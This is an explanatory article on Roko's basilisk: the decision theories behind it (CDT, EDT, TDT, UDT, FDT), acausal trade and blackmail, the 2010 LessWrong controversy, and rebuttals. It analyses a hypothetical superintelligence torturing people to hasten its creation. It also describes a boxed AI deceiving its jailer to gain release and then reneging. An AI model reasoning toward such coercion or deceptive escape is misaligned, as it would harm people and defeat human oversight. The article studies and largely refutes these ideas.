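# Roko's basilisk and timeless and updateless decision theory: why the theories seem open to blackmail, and the proposed repairs

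## The decision theories behind the argument

In 2010, a user called Roko posted the argument now known as Roko's basilisk on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence. Roko argued that a future superintelligence could pressure people alive today simply by being the kind of agent that would punish those who did not help create it. The argument draws on timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT), two theories of rational choice that contributors to the site were developing at the time. Under both theories, an agent's choice can depend on an accurate model of another agent that it cannot affect. This allows parties who never meet to cooperate, and it seems they can also blackmail each other.

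Decision theorists mostly agree that an agent should take the action with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. They disagree about the probabilities, because they disagree about what the agent should suppose about the rest of the world when she imagines taking an action that she may not in fact take. Their views lead to the same choice in everyday cases, but to different choices when something else in the world is correlated with the agent's choice without being caused by it.

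### Newcomb's problem and the twin

The standard example is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take two boxes or only the second. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before she chooses, a predictor studies her and puts the million in box B if and only if it predicts that she will leave box A behind. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), whose figures are used here, gives the predictor a record of 99% accuracy.

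An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act she would most like to learn she had taken. If she learned that she had taken only box B, she would have a 99% chance of a million dollars, worth $990,000 in expectation. If she learned that she had taken both boxes, she would have a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000, worth $11,000 in expectation. So she takes only box B.

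Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences. Nothing she does now can change what box B holds. If p is the probability that box B is full, taking box B alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more at every value of p, so she takes both. The predictor has usually foreseen this and left box B empty, so she usually leaves with $1,000.

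Causal theorists know that agents who follow their theory end up with less money. They traditionally answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a rational person is no more to blame for missing the reward than for missing a million dollars offered to anyone who believes that the sky is green. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent takes, not to how she reasons, and that the choice of boxes is up to her. They concede that they cannot yet define a "fair" problem exactly. Someone who responds only to actions can still single out one agent by keeping a copy of her and punishing anybody who acts as the copy does. He will always punish that agent and may spare others.

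Newcomb's problem makes EDT look like the better theory, but other cases count against it. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes one in which a gene makes its carriers fond of chewing gum and also prone to fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum protects the throat, whether or not a person has the gene. Among carriers, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of abstainers, and among everyone else the figures are 8% and 11%. Everyone therefore does better to chew, but an EDT agent abstains because deciding to chew would be evidence that she carries the gene. Some defenders of EDT answer that an agent who notices her own craving for gum already has this evidence, and that chewing adds nothing to it. They believe the same defence leads her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

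A theory that recommends both taking one box and chewing the gum would be convenient, but many philosophers have thought that no consistent theory could do so. In both cases, a background fact that the agent cannot influence settles whether she gets the large prize, and she then decides whether to take a small sure gain. Yudkowsky argues that the cases differ even by CDT's own standards, because a CDT agent would treat them differently if she could precommit, that is, bind herself in advance to an action she may later prefer not to take. Before the predictor has examined her, she would gladly bind herself to take one box, because that causes the predictor to fill it. She would never bind herself to avoid gum, because that has no effect on the gene.

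Another agent can play the predictor's part without trying to predict anything. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent and her psychological twin are in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. A CDT agent defects, because her choice has no effect on her twin and defecting brings an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each receives $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates, because it would be good news to learn that she had. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this is a version of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the contents of box B.

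### The choice as the output of a computation

Under TDT, which Yudkowsky described on LessWrong in August 2009 in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, an agent should choose as though she controlled the logical output of the abstract computation that her deliberation carries out. If that computation also runs elsewhere, or if someone else has an accurate model of it, her choice determines the output there too.

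The 2010 paper leads up to this with an example of two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, each about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected both, transistor by transistor, and confirmed that they work, but you have not done the multiplication. A trustworthy source tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. You would accept even odds on either number for either screen, but you would not pay ten cents for a ticket worth $100 if the Mongolian screen shows the first number and the Neptunian screen the second. Standard causal diagrams do not account for this. Once you know the complete physical state of two dice, seeing how one lands tells you nothing more about how the other will land. Seeing one calculator's screen still tells you what the other will show, although no signal passes between them, because you do not yet know the answer to the multiplication. Yudkowsky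 therefore adds to the diagram a node that stands for the product of 678 and 987, with an arrow to each screen. The node represents one more thing about which the agent is uncertain, and he does not claim that numbers physically act on the world.

His second step is to treat the agent's own decision as a node of this kind. He gives the example of Andy, a human mind that runs on a computer. At seven in the morning, experimenters copy Andy and put the copy through Newcomb's problem, playing a recording which says that box B is already full or empty. They fill the real box B according to what the copy does, and at eight the original Andy hears the same recording and chooses. An observer would expect the two to choose alike, just as he would expect the two calculators to agree. Suppose the observer is Bob, a causal decision theorist. He correctly predicts Andy's winnings in game after game, but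 when his own turn comes he treats his choice as unconnected with his copy's, which requires him to imagine one computation giving two different answers. A TDT agent does not imagine that. When she considers taking one box, she imagines her copy doing the same and box B being full, so she takes one box. She also chews the gum, because the gene does not run a copy of her deliberation.

Yudkowsky and Soares later named this relation subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems that compute the same function both depend subjunctively on that function. If one working calculator shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, any other working calculator will show 7,336 for the same sum, even if the two have no shared history. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. A scribe who copies down what a calculator shows would have written something else if it had shown something else. If two calculators both happen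 to be pink, their colors are not subjunctively dependent, because repainting one would leave the other pink. Subjunctive dependence comes in degrees. A calculator can malfunction and a predictor can work from a rough model, and such errors weaken the link without removing it.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which the 2017 paper introduced, builds its rule on this relation. Set beside the two older theories, with V for the value of the outcome, x for what the agent has observed and a for the action under consideration, the rules read:

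- EDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)
- CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E stands for the expected value, given whatever follows the bar. The do operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. It means setting a variable by hand and recomputing everything downstream of it, while leaving the rest alone. EDT has no do, so it keeps every correlation between the act and the world, including the one that runs through the gene. CDT applies do to the physical act and keeps only what the act causes. FDT applies do to the output of the agent's decision function, given her beliefs P, her map G of what depends on what, and her observation x. For each possible output a, she supposes that her decision procedure, given what she now knows, outputs a, and that everything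 that depends on that output changes with it. She then chooses the output that leads to the best outcome. The rule doesn't require her to believe that a signal travels back in time from the choice to the prediction.

A decision function's output is logically necessary, so asking what would follow from a different output is like asking what would follow if 6,288 and 1,048 had a different sum. Pearl showed how to work out a causal graph from observation and experiment, but no comparable method exists for the wider graph that FDT needs. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of the theory, though they regard the difficulty as technical and remark that people handle such questions well enough in practice. That is plausible for twins and calculators, because the dependencies are given in the description of the problem. It is much less plausible for a living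 person and a machine that nobody has built, and without the graph an agent cannot use FDT's rule to choose.

### Choosing before looking

A version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes shows another feature of the FDT rule. The predictor puts the million in box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both boxes are full. Should she leave the $1,000 in box A?

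CDT and EDT agents both take the extra $1,000. Each takes as given that box B is full, compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, and picks the larger sum. A predictor can anticipate that reasoning, so such agents nearly always find box B empty.

An FDT agent who sees that box B is full leaves the $1,000, because being disposed to do so gives her a higher expected payoff. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if she found box B empty. Suppose first that she would take only box B if it were full. With probability 0.99 the predictor gets this right, and she collects $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 it errs, she finds box B empty, and she collects $1,000 with probability q. Her expected payoff is $990,000 + $10q. Now suppose that she would take both boxes if box B were full. With probability 0.99 the predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty, and she collects $1,000 with probability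 q. With probability 0.01 it errs, and she collects $1,001,000. Her expected payoff is $10,010 + $990q. An agent who finds box B empty does better by taking both boxes, so q is 1, and the expected payoffs are $990,010 if she would leave the $1,000 when box B is full and $11,000 if she would take it.

Strangely, she gives weight to cases in which the million is absent even though she can see it. The CDT rule conditions on the observation x, which appears after the bar, so the sum leaves out every world in which she would have seen something else. In the FDT rule, x appears only inside the decision function. It specifies that she is choosing her output on seeing a full box, but it doesn't rule out any worlds. That output appears both in her own choice of boxes and in the model of her that the predictor ran before she saw anything.

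Yudkowsky and Soares offer several arguments that leaving the $1,000 is wise. CDT and EDT agents would themselves pay to be bound in advance to leave it, and an agent who reliably acts as she would have bound herself to act gets the same benefit without the expense. An EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold, which is an awkward thing for a theory of rationality to recommend. They also cite a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and will take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. A CDT or EDT agent would see no reason to pay once in the city, so the driver will almost certainly leave her in the desert. Many people who would pay the driver would also take both transparent boxes, though the two problems have the same structure. The argument for taking both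 boxes is still hard to dismiss, because the agent can see the $1,000 and would lose nothing by taking it.

The idea of leaving the observation out of the calculation goes back to Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor who grew tired of waiting for Yudkowsky to publish TDT and pieced together his own theory. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being an AI with source code S, which receives a string X containing all its memories and sense data and must return a string Y. The AI considers what follows if S returns Y rather than another string when given X. Any program that calls S with X will receive Y, as will any program that calls a logically equivalent routine with X. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program with S somewhere inside it. The AI has preferences over how a range of possible programs run, and it picks the output that makes them run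 best by those preferences, weighting each program by its prior probability. It never removes the programs that its observations have ruled out. Such a program affects the choice if the AI's output makes a difference in it, and otherwise cancels from the comparison.

Dai's first example, counterfactual mugging, shows how much this can require of an agent. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the AI for $100. On tails, it pays the AI $10,000 if it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. An agent who updates on that fact sees only a loss in paying, because the $10,000 was available only on tails. In Dai's version, the AI starts with $100. If it is disposed to pay, it ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If it is disposed to refuse, it ends with $100 either way. A UDT agent therefore pays. An agent who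 leaves the $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem still gets the million she can see, but an agent who pays Omega gets nothing back in the actual world.

Most agents would agree to play Omega's game before the coin toss. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* explains how the point at which they would stop agreeing depends on their decision theory. A CDT agent agrees to pay if someone asks her before Omega scans her to make its prediction, because her promise then affects the scan. After the scan she refuses, even if the coin is still in the air. An EDT agent agrees until she learns how the coin fell, under the usual assumption that she treats her own decision as evidence of what Omega's simulation does. A UDT agent gives the same answer at every stage. She acts as if she had made every commitment she would have wanted to make, without having to think of them beforehand.

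Dai's first formulation chose an output for each input separately, and in February 2010 he found a fault in it. Suppose an agent sees the result of a coin flip and then names either $10 or $20. She receives that sum only if she would have named the same sum had the coin landed the other way. If she optimises each answer separately, she may name $10 in both cases, because in each case she expects that she would name $10 in the other and must match it. In the repaired version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a whole policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation she might make. McAllister (2011) sets out the procedure in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Before taking any input into account, the agent computes EU(f) for every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs. EU(f) is the sum over all possible histories E of M(f, E) × U(E), where U(E) is the value of E and M(f, E) is the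 probability that the agent's mathematical intuition gives E if she adopts f. She finds the best mapping, f*, and on receiving input X returns f*(X). In the coin game, the best mapping assigns $20 to both results.

TDT, UDT and FDT are now grouped under the name logical decision theory (LDT), but they are not interchangeable. Under TDT, the agent chooses the output of her computation rather than a single act, but she still updates on what she sees before she chooses, so she does not pay Omega. UDT drops the updating. FDT as published is a rule for choosing single actions, though Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version for choosing policies and that the difference matters in some problems with several agents. The inventors also disagree on how the agent should work out what would happen if her computation had a different output. FDT performs surgery on a graph, as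 CDT does. According to a remark by Soares that LessWrong reproduces, Dai hopes instead for something closer to EDT, in which the agent conditions on her action while uncertain about logical facts.

### What cooperation requires

None of these theories makes an agent generous. An FDT agent cooperates with her twin because she does better that way. She defects as readily as a CDT agent against an opponent whose choice has nothing to do with hers. To cooperate, she needs a reason to think that the other's choice depends on her own.

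The payoffs determine how strongly the other player's choice must depend on hers for cooperating to be the better choice. Let d be the probability that the other player cooperates if she cooperates, minus the probability that the other player cooperates if she defects. Cooperating is better when d times the value to her of the other's cooperation exceeds what she gives up by cooperating. In the dollar version of the twin's dilemma, the other's cooperation is worth $1,000,000 to her and her own costs her $1,000, so d only has to exceed a tenth of a percentage point. It must be much larger when the two amounts are closer together. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses a dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and the other gets 0. There d must exceed one half. If the opponent is equally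 likely to match her choice whether she cooperates or defects, this means matching it more than 75% of the time. In the paper's own example the opponent matches it 90% of the time, so cooperating brings her 1.8 on average and defecting 1.2.

A high chance that the other agent will cooperate is therefore no reason to cooperate. If he cooperates regardless of what the first agent does, d is zero. It is also zero if he would like to reward cooperators but can't identify them. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor must be able to predict the agent, but the agent only needs to know that the predictor is accurate and what it does with its prediction. For mutual cooperation, each agent must model the other well enough, or run the same reasoning, and must know that the other does so too and acts on it. Identical agents who know they are identical meet these conditions automatically, which is why the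 examples use twins.

Cooperation is not guaranteed between agents who merely resemble each other, and the founders of these theories knew this. A comment under Dai's 2009 post describes two skilled people who each design an AI. The two AIs then play a single prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's source code. The commenter thinks it reasonable for the designers themselves to defect in such a game, and concludes that they should also build machines that defect, even if this requires an ad hoc exception in otherwise timeless or updateless code. The commenter admits to being confused by this result. Two machines that both follow an updateless theory do not necessarily run the same computation, and neither can check whether they do if it cannot see the other's code.

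When the conditions do hold, agents can trade regardless of the distance or time between them. Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who have no causal contact, in which each acts on a model of the other. Suppose two civilisations are too far apart to exchange signals. Each could give up 1 unit of value to bring about something in its own region that the other values at 2. If each works out that the other exists, what it wants, and that it will do its part if and only if its model of its partner does the same, then both give up 1 and gain 2. This is Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma with 1 subtracted from every payoff, and it has the same threshold. Each must believe that its own decision to cooperate raises the probability that the other cooperates by more than 0.5.

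Unlike ordinary traders, an acausal trader cannot inspect the goods, go to court, or stop dealing with a cheat, and it will never learn whether the other side delivered. It must rely entirely on its model of the other side. To get that model right, it has to pick out one partner with particular wants from all the agents that might exist, and correctly work out how that partner reasons about agents like the trader.

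## The case that timeless and updateless agents invite blackmail from the future

An agent that can be relied on to keep a promise after it stops benefiting from it can also be relied on to carry out a threat. Roko replaced the offer in acausal trade with a threat. The result is acausal blackmail, in which the blackmailer sends no message and the threat works only because the victim models the blackmailer. In Roko's scenario, the blackmailer could not send a message because it does not exist yet.

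The post, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", appeared on 23 July 2010. RationalWiki, a wiki whose editors mock many of the ideas popular on LessWrong, reports in its article *Roko's basilisk* that Roko was then an intern at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), the organisation behind LessWrong. SIAI later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The day before the post appeared, Roko had written about altruists who struggle to give everything to a cause without neglecting the people they love. His new post proposed a solution for them and also described the threat.

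### Roko's premises

In its strongest form, the argument has six premises:

1. A superintelligent AI will exist one day, and it will have the power to treat people however it chooses.
2. It will prefer to have come into existence sooner, or with more certainty.
3. Some people alive today can bring that about by giving money.
4. Some of these people can foresee how the AI would treat them, and the AI will be able to work out who they were and what they gave.
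5. The AI can punish them, or punish simulations of them, and they care about this in advance.
6. The AI chooses its policy with an eye to how people who predict that policy will respond.

If enough of the people who foresaw the punishment would give in, the AI does best to punish those who held back. Roko wrote that the AI might have precommitted to punish every potential donor who knew about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) but gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them.

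The fourth premise explains why the AI would spare the ignorant. A threat can influence only people who know of it. Roko therefore expected the AI to concentrate on people who had thought about the argument, because they had a better chance of simulating the AI's reasoning. He imagined a future that would be delightful for everybody who had ignored existential risk and hellish for perhaps the least generous half of those who had worked to reduce it. Giving more out of fear would not make a donor safe, because the AI has a reason to threaten donors who respond to fear.

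The fifth premise is easy to accept for people who live to see the AI, but others would be dead by then. Roko suggested that the AI might simulate them, first to predict what they would do and then to punish the simulation for it. RationalWiki objects that an accurate simulation would require a vast amount of information that no longer exists, and that the punishment would not deter anyone who regards a copy of herself as someone else. The second objection goes a little too far, since a person can dread the torture of a stranger, but seeing the copy as someone else would weaken the threat for most people. Yudkowsky holds that a copy of a person is the same person, and RationalWiki reports that many of the people distressed by the argument seemed to agree with him.

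### Alice and Bob

The decision theory is easier to follow with two agents and no superintelligence. In the version on LessWrong, Alice lives before Bob but knows his program exactly. Bob is programmed to do things she likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice can work this out before he exists, so if she is certain that he will exist one day, his threat affects her now.

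Suppose Alice loses 10 if she pays Bob and 100 if he punishes her. Bob gains 50 if she pays and loses 1 if he punishes her. Without a threat, she would pay nothing.

| | Alice pays | Alice refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Bob punishes refusal | Alice −10, Bob +50 | Alice −100, Bob −1 |
| Bob never punishes | Alice −10, Bob +50 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

A Bob who follows CDT never punishes. By the time he exists, Alice has either paid or refused, and he cannot cause her to have acted differently. He has no reason to hurt her if she paid, and if she refused, punishing her would only lower his payoff by 1. Alice can see this in his program, so she keeps her 10.

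Now suppose that Bob compares whole policies. Alice predicts what he will do by running his program, or something equivalent, in her head. So when he considers a policy of punishing refusal, he assumes that she would have predicted it. If he expects her to pay in response, that policy brings him 50 and never punishing brings him nothing, so he adopts the threat. Since she pays, he never has to spend the 1 on punishing her.

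He does not need to be confident that she will pay. Let a be the probability that she pays if his policy is to punish refusal. The policy is then worth 50a − (1 − a) to him, which is positive whenever a is greater than 1/51, or about 2%. If he threatened a thousand people like Alice and only 20 paid, he would gain 1,000 from them and lose 980 by punishing the rest. Disturbingly, a threat can be worth making even if nearly everyone refuses, and those who refuse then suffer because a few others would have paid.

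But if Alice has never modelled Bob, a policy of punishing her doesn't make her more likely to pay. Bob then gains nothing from the threat and loses 1 each time he carries it out. Blackmail, like cooperation between twins, works only when the agents' choices depend on each other, which protects anyone who has not heard of the blackmailer or cannot predict him.

LessWrong's account treats TDT and UDT alike here, but the calculation fits UDT better. When Bob acts, he can see whether Alice paid. If he uses UDT, he still counts the possibilities in which she paid, so he punishes her for refusing if that was the best policy beforehand. If he uses TDT, he updates on what he sees, so once he knows that Alice refused, he may see only disadvantages in punishing her. To make the threat credible, he would have to commit to it before he found out what she had done. Roko's wording allows for this, since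 he wrote that the AI "may have precommitted".

### Would Bob punish, and should Alice pay?

Roko's argument depends on two easily confused claims: that Bob would carry out the threat, and that Alice should give in to it. Either could be true without the other. Someone might build a Bob who punishes refusal whether or not it profits him, and whether Alice should give in would still be an open question. Or it might be sensible to give in to a blackmailer who was certain to punish, even if no real AI would ever be one.

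The claim about Bob requires him to reject CDT, but the claim about Alice holds even if she follows it. Alice acts before Bob, and her payment causes him to spare her, so if she is sure of his program, under CDT she should give up 10 to avoid losing 100. In this example, the blackmail therefore works on a victim who follows CDT, although people often describe the basilisk as a danger to those who have accepted TDT.

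If Alice has doubts, she should pay only when the probability that Bob will exist and punish her for refusing is above 10%. Some months after his post, Roko wrote that he wished he had never come across these ideas, and put the probability of harm at about 1 in 500. At that probability, Alice would have a reason to pay only if she would lose more than 5,000 from the punishment, instead of 100. An argument of this kind therefore needs a punishment as extreme as torture to make up for a small probability.

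This is why many people have compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should live as a believer because even a small chance of eternal reward or punishment outweighs any earthly sacrifice. The usual objection to the wager is that some other god might punish those who believed for selfish reasons. Another AI might likewise punish Alice for helping Bob. If she thinks the two AIs equally likely and their punishments equally bad, the threats cancel out and she should keep her money. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky pointed out in the original discussion that there could be an opposing AI, and Roko raised the same objection to his own argument in 2020. For Bob's threat to work, Alice would need some reason to expect Bob in particular, and it is hard to see where she would get one.

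Even if she does have such a reason, the two claims depend on each other. Bob gains from the threat only if he expects her to give in, and she has a reason to give in only if she expects him to punish her. Suppose instead that he expects her to refuse whatever he does. He would then lose 1 by making the threat and gain nothing, so he does not make it, and she is right to refuse. The payoffs and Bob's way of reasoning are the same in both cases, and Roko's argument does not show why the two of them should end up with a threat and a payment rather than neither. In his first reply to the post, Yudkowsky recommended a general policy of refusing to give in, while accepting acausal trades that benefit both sides.

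According to LessWrong, nobody has formally shown that any logical decision theory gives in to blackmail, or in what circumstances it would. If TDT or UDT did give in, that would suggest it is not the correct theory of rational choice. Nor has anyone formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail, so whether these theories give in remains an open question.

### Why the blackmailer was supposed to be benevolent

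Roko's blackmailer was the "Friendly" AI that SIAI hoped to see built, the one humanity would get if everything went right. One proposed goal for this AI, still under discussion in 2010, was what Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). An AI with this goal would work out what humanity would want if people were better informed and their values had developed further, and would then pursue that.

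The superintelligence would have a benevolent motive for blackmail. More than 150,000 people die every day, and if it could save them, it would want to exist as early as possible. If frightening donors brought it forward by one day, a simple utilitarian count might favour doing so, even if that meant torturing some of those who held back. Roko conceded that this would be unjust but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

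Roko's argument is weakest where it moves from CEV to a utilitarian count. CEV is meant to capture what people would want on reflection, and most people are appalled by torture and blackmail. Yudkowsky made this objection and denied that an AI that behaved this way could be called friendly or even utilitarian. To answer him, Roko would have to show that better-informed people would come to approve of torturing reluctant donors. But the blackmail itself does not depend on CEV. Any AI that would benefit from having been built earlier has the same incentive as Bob, and Yudkowsky later said that he had regarded CEV as a red herring from the start. If Roko drops CEV from the argument, he loses his objection to CEV, and the victim's position becomes less clear because she has to guess which AI is threatening her and what it wants.

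Roko offered all this as a reason not to build such an AI. Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, cites an exchange in the comments on the post. A commenter named Gerard remarked that threats of torture would make people storm SIAI with pitchforks rather than donate. Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. He wanted to replace CEV with a goal that would leave the AI unable to use negative incentives on people who were trying to reduce existential risk. Bensinger points out that someone who says an AI of a certain kind would torture those who failed to help build it may be arguing that nobody should build it, as Roko was, rather than that people should help.

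Roko opposed building the blackmailer, but his post also offered donors a cheap way to comply with it. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. A donor could buy a lottery ticket with a firm commitment to give all the winnings to AI research. She would win and pay in some branch, and Roko thought that this would fulfil her side of the bargain. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this himself, he answered "sure", so he seems to have taken the threat seriously enough to act on it.

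### The ban and the reputation of the argument

Yudkowsky replied in the comments, much of it in capital letters. He called Roko an idiot and told readers not to think about blackmailing superintelligences in enough detail to give them a motive to follow through. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew the necessary detail, and was not sure he knew it himself. Within about four hours he had deleted the post and its whole discussion. He wrote in a notice that the original version had caused psychological damage to some readers, which was reason enough to remove it even if everything in it was false. Roko had mentioned in the post that one person at SIAI was having terrible nightmares about the idea.

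The ban on the topic lasted a little over five years, until October 2015. In early 2011, another user began to call the argument "Roko's basilisk", after a 1988 story by David Langford about an image that destroys the minds of people who see it.

Readers could easily conclude from all this that Yudkowsky thought the argument was sound. In his comment, he assumed that modelling a blackmailer accurately enough could give it a motive, and he did not clearly say that he thought Roko's scenario was wrong. He later explained on Reddit that he had never thought Roko might be right about CEV. He had worried that somebody might find a variant that worked, and he thought nobody would benefit from reading about it. In 2014 he described some obstacles to the blackmail, chiefly that an AI would rather have people believe the threat than spend resources on carrying it out.

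A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor described an idea so horrible that merely knowing about it made it more likely to come true, and wrote that LessWrong's users "really do believe that". The passage grew into its own article. Since LessWrong's users could not discuss the subject on their own site, RationalWiki remained the main source on it for several years. Its editors mistook the argument for an appeal to support Yudkowsky's programme, the reverse of what Roko intended. Bensinger found the same mistake in Business Insider and other outlets, and noted that nobody who described the basilisk as a fundraising argument had cited anyone who used it that way.

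David Auerbach's July 2014 *Slate* article, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", brought the story to a wider audience. Auerbach wrote that at least some LessWrong members accepted all the preconditions of the argument, and that it posed no threat to anyone who did not. He understood the mechanism better than most reporters, explaining that an AI would have a reason to blackmail only people who would respond. But he gave no evidence of how many members believed the argument. According to LessWrong, none of the outside accounts that repeated the claim that members believed it had offered any evidence except the moderation.

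The limited evidence suggests that most users rejected the argument. According to both Bensinger and LessWrong's own account, commenters dismissed it at once, and Gwern, a long-standing user, reported that only a few people took it very seriously. These are the site's own people defending its reputation, so their word alone would not be enough. But RationalWiki's editors, who had no wish to flatter LessWrong, agree that the deleted comments contained extensive refutations, and complain that the ban hid them from the people who most needed them.

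A minority of readers took the basilisk seriously. According to RationalWiki, some commenters on the original post protested that Roko had put them in greater danger by telling them about it, and some users tried to work out how to erase all traces of themselves so that no future AI could reconstruct them. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a Freethought Blogs post by an outsider who finds the idea absurd, still calls it unclear how seriously people took it. The closest thing to a count is a 2016 survey of LessWrong's current and former community, which asked whether respondents had ever felt anxious about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 who answered, 79.4% said no, 8.8% said yes, and 11.8% said yes, but only because they worried about everything. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for the whole community. Those who said yes also may not have believed the argument,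 since people can feel anxious about an argument they reject. RationalWiki's editors wrote their article partly because distressed LessWrong readers kept emailing them for help, and they observed that the basilisk could badly upset people who knew it was silly.

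## The reply that the blackmailer has no reason to carry out the threat

A common objection on LessWrong in 2010 was that Bob would never punish anyone, because torturing people for their past choices would only waste resources. If that is right, Alice has nothing to fear from Bob, whether or not she would give in to threats.

### Why the causal objection is not enough

Yudkowsky discussed this objection in an August 2014 Reddit comment, which LessWrong reproduces. He called it the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk and noted that causal decision theory (CDT) makes it precise.

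Yudkowsky did not think this settled the matter, because the same reasoning leads an agent to defect against her twin. Someone who thinks she should cooperate has rejected the principle that an agent should consider only what her act causes, and so cannot use it to show that Bob would not punish. He added that his own theory was one of many challenges in the academic literature to the view that rational agents always defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Most of these challenges also weaken the causal objection to the basilisk.

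The causal objection therefore protects Alice only from an AI that follows CDT or something close to it. A CDT agent would bind herself to take one box before the predictor examines her, which suggests that advanced AIs would abandon CDT. Anthony DiGiovanni disputes this in a comment under *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. He argues that an agent can keep commitments that causally influence what others predict about it without acting the same way where no such influence exists. If acting that way leaves the agent worse off, as it does in a one-off counterfactual mugging, he expects selection to work against agents who do it. Alice forms her picture of Bob before he exists, so a Bob who starts out with CDT would see no benefit in binding himself to punish her. This makes the causal objection harder to dismiss than Yudkowsky's remarks suggest. But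 an AI's builders might give it a logical decision theory from the start, and nobody knows which theory a future superintelligence would follow.

### Why Bob would rather bluff

Yudkowsky's next obstacle applies even if Bob uses TDT or UDT. A blackmailer would much prefer that his victim believe the threat while he uses no resources to carry it out. Not torturing anyone is Bob's equivalent of defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player does best by defecting while the other player cooperates because he expects both to cooperate.

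The earlier calculation left out this option, because it assumed that Alice knew Bob's program. Suppose again that Bob gains 50 if Alice pays and loses 1 if he punishes her. Let a be the probability that she pays if he would really punish her, and b the probability that she pays if he is bluffing. The two policies are then worth:

- Real threat: 50a − (1 − a)
- Bluff: 50b

If Alice knows Bob's program exactly, she never pays a bluffer, so b is zero and the real threat is worth making whenever a is above about 2%, as before. If she cannot tell a real threat from a bluff, a and b are equal, and a real threat never does better than a bluff. It brings Bob 1 − a less, which is what he would expect to lose by punishing her. For example, if she pays half the time in either case, a real threat brings him 24.5 and a bluff brings him 25.

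### What Alice would have to know

Bob therefore has a reason to punish Alice only if she can rule out a bluff. Yudkowsky wrote that, as he understood the situation, nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to make themselves open to this kind of blackmail, even if they tried. He allowed that two AIs might know each other well enough to cooperate with confidence in a prisoner's dilemma, if both badly wanted to. But Alice has no reason to make such an effort, since succeeding would only give Bob a motive to hurt her.

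Soares's essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* explains what kind of knowledge is missing. The predictor in Newcomb's problem doesn't need to be good at predicting, since with the usual prizes an agent should take one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. But whether the predictor fills the opaque box must depend at least slightly on what the agent will do.

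Soares applies this to a person who has locked up an AI that wants only to make paperclips. She considers releasing it in exchange for half the universe. She studies its code, does not understand much of it, and guesses that there is a 50% chance the AI will keep the bargain. That would give her a quarter of the universe on average, so she lets it out. Later the AI considers whether to give her the half it promised. It can see that she would have released any AI that looked the same to her, including one that meant to cheat, so it would gain nothing by keeping the bargain and would lose half the universe. Although an AI in this position has a reason to let her understand it, it has a stronger reason to make her merely think she understands it.

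The same applies to threats. Alice may reasonably guess that there is a 50% chance Bob will punish her, and this may frighten her into paying. But if she would have made the same guess had Bob been bluffing, her payment does not depend on whether he follows through.

A belief about Bob can be correct without depending on what he does. Suppose someone says, without doing the multiplication, that 678 times 987 has six digits. He is right, but he would have said the same whether the answer was 669,186 or 669,168, so he has not modelled the calculation that decides between them. Likewise, someone who imagines a superintelligence that punishes people has not run the computation that would show what any particular superintelligence would do.

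Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, wrote *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) for the anxious newcomers who contact the site about once a month. Raemon would want at least a planet-sized brain before trying to make a specific, conditional deal with an AI, because the deal would require simulating the AI in great detail, and "a human vaguely imagining a hypothetical future AI does not count".

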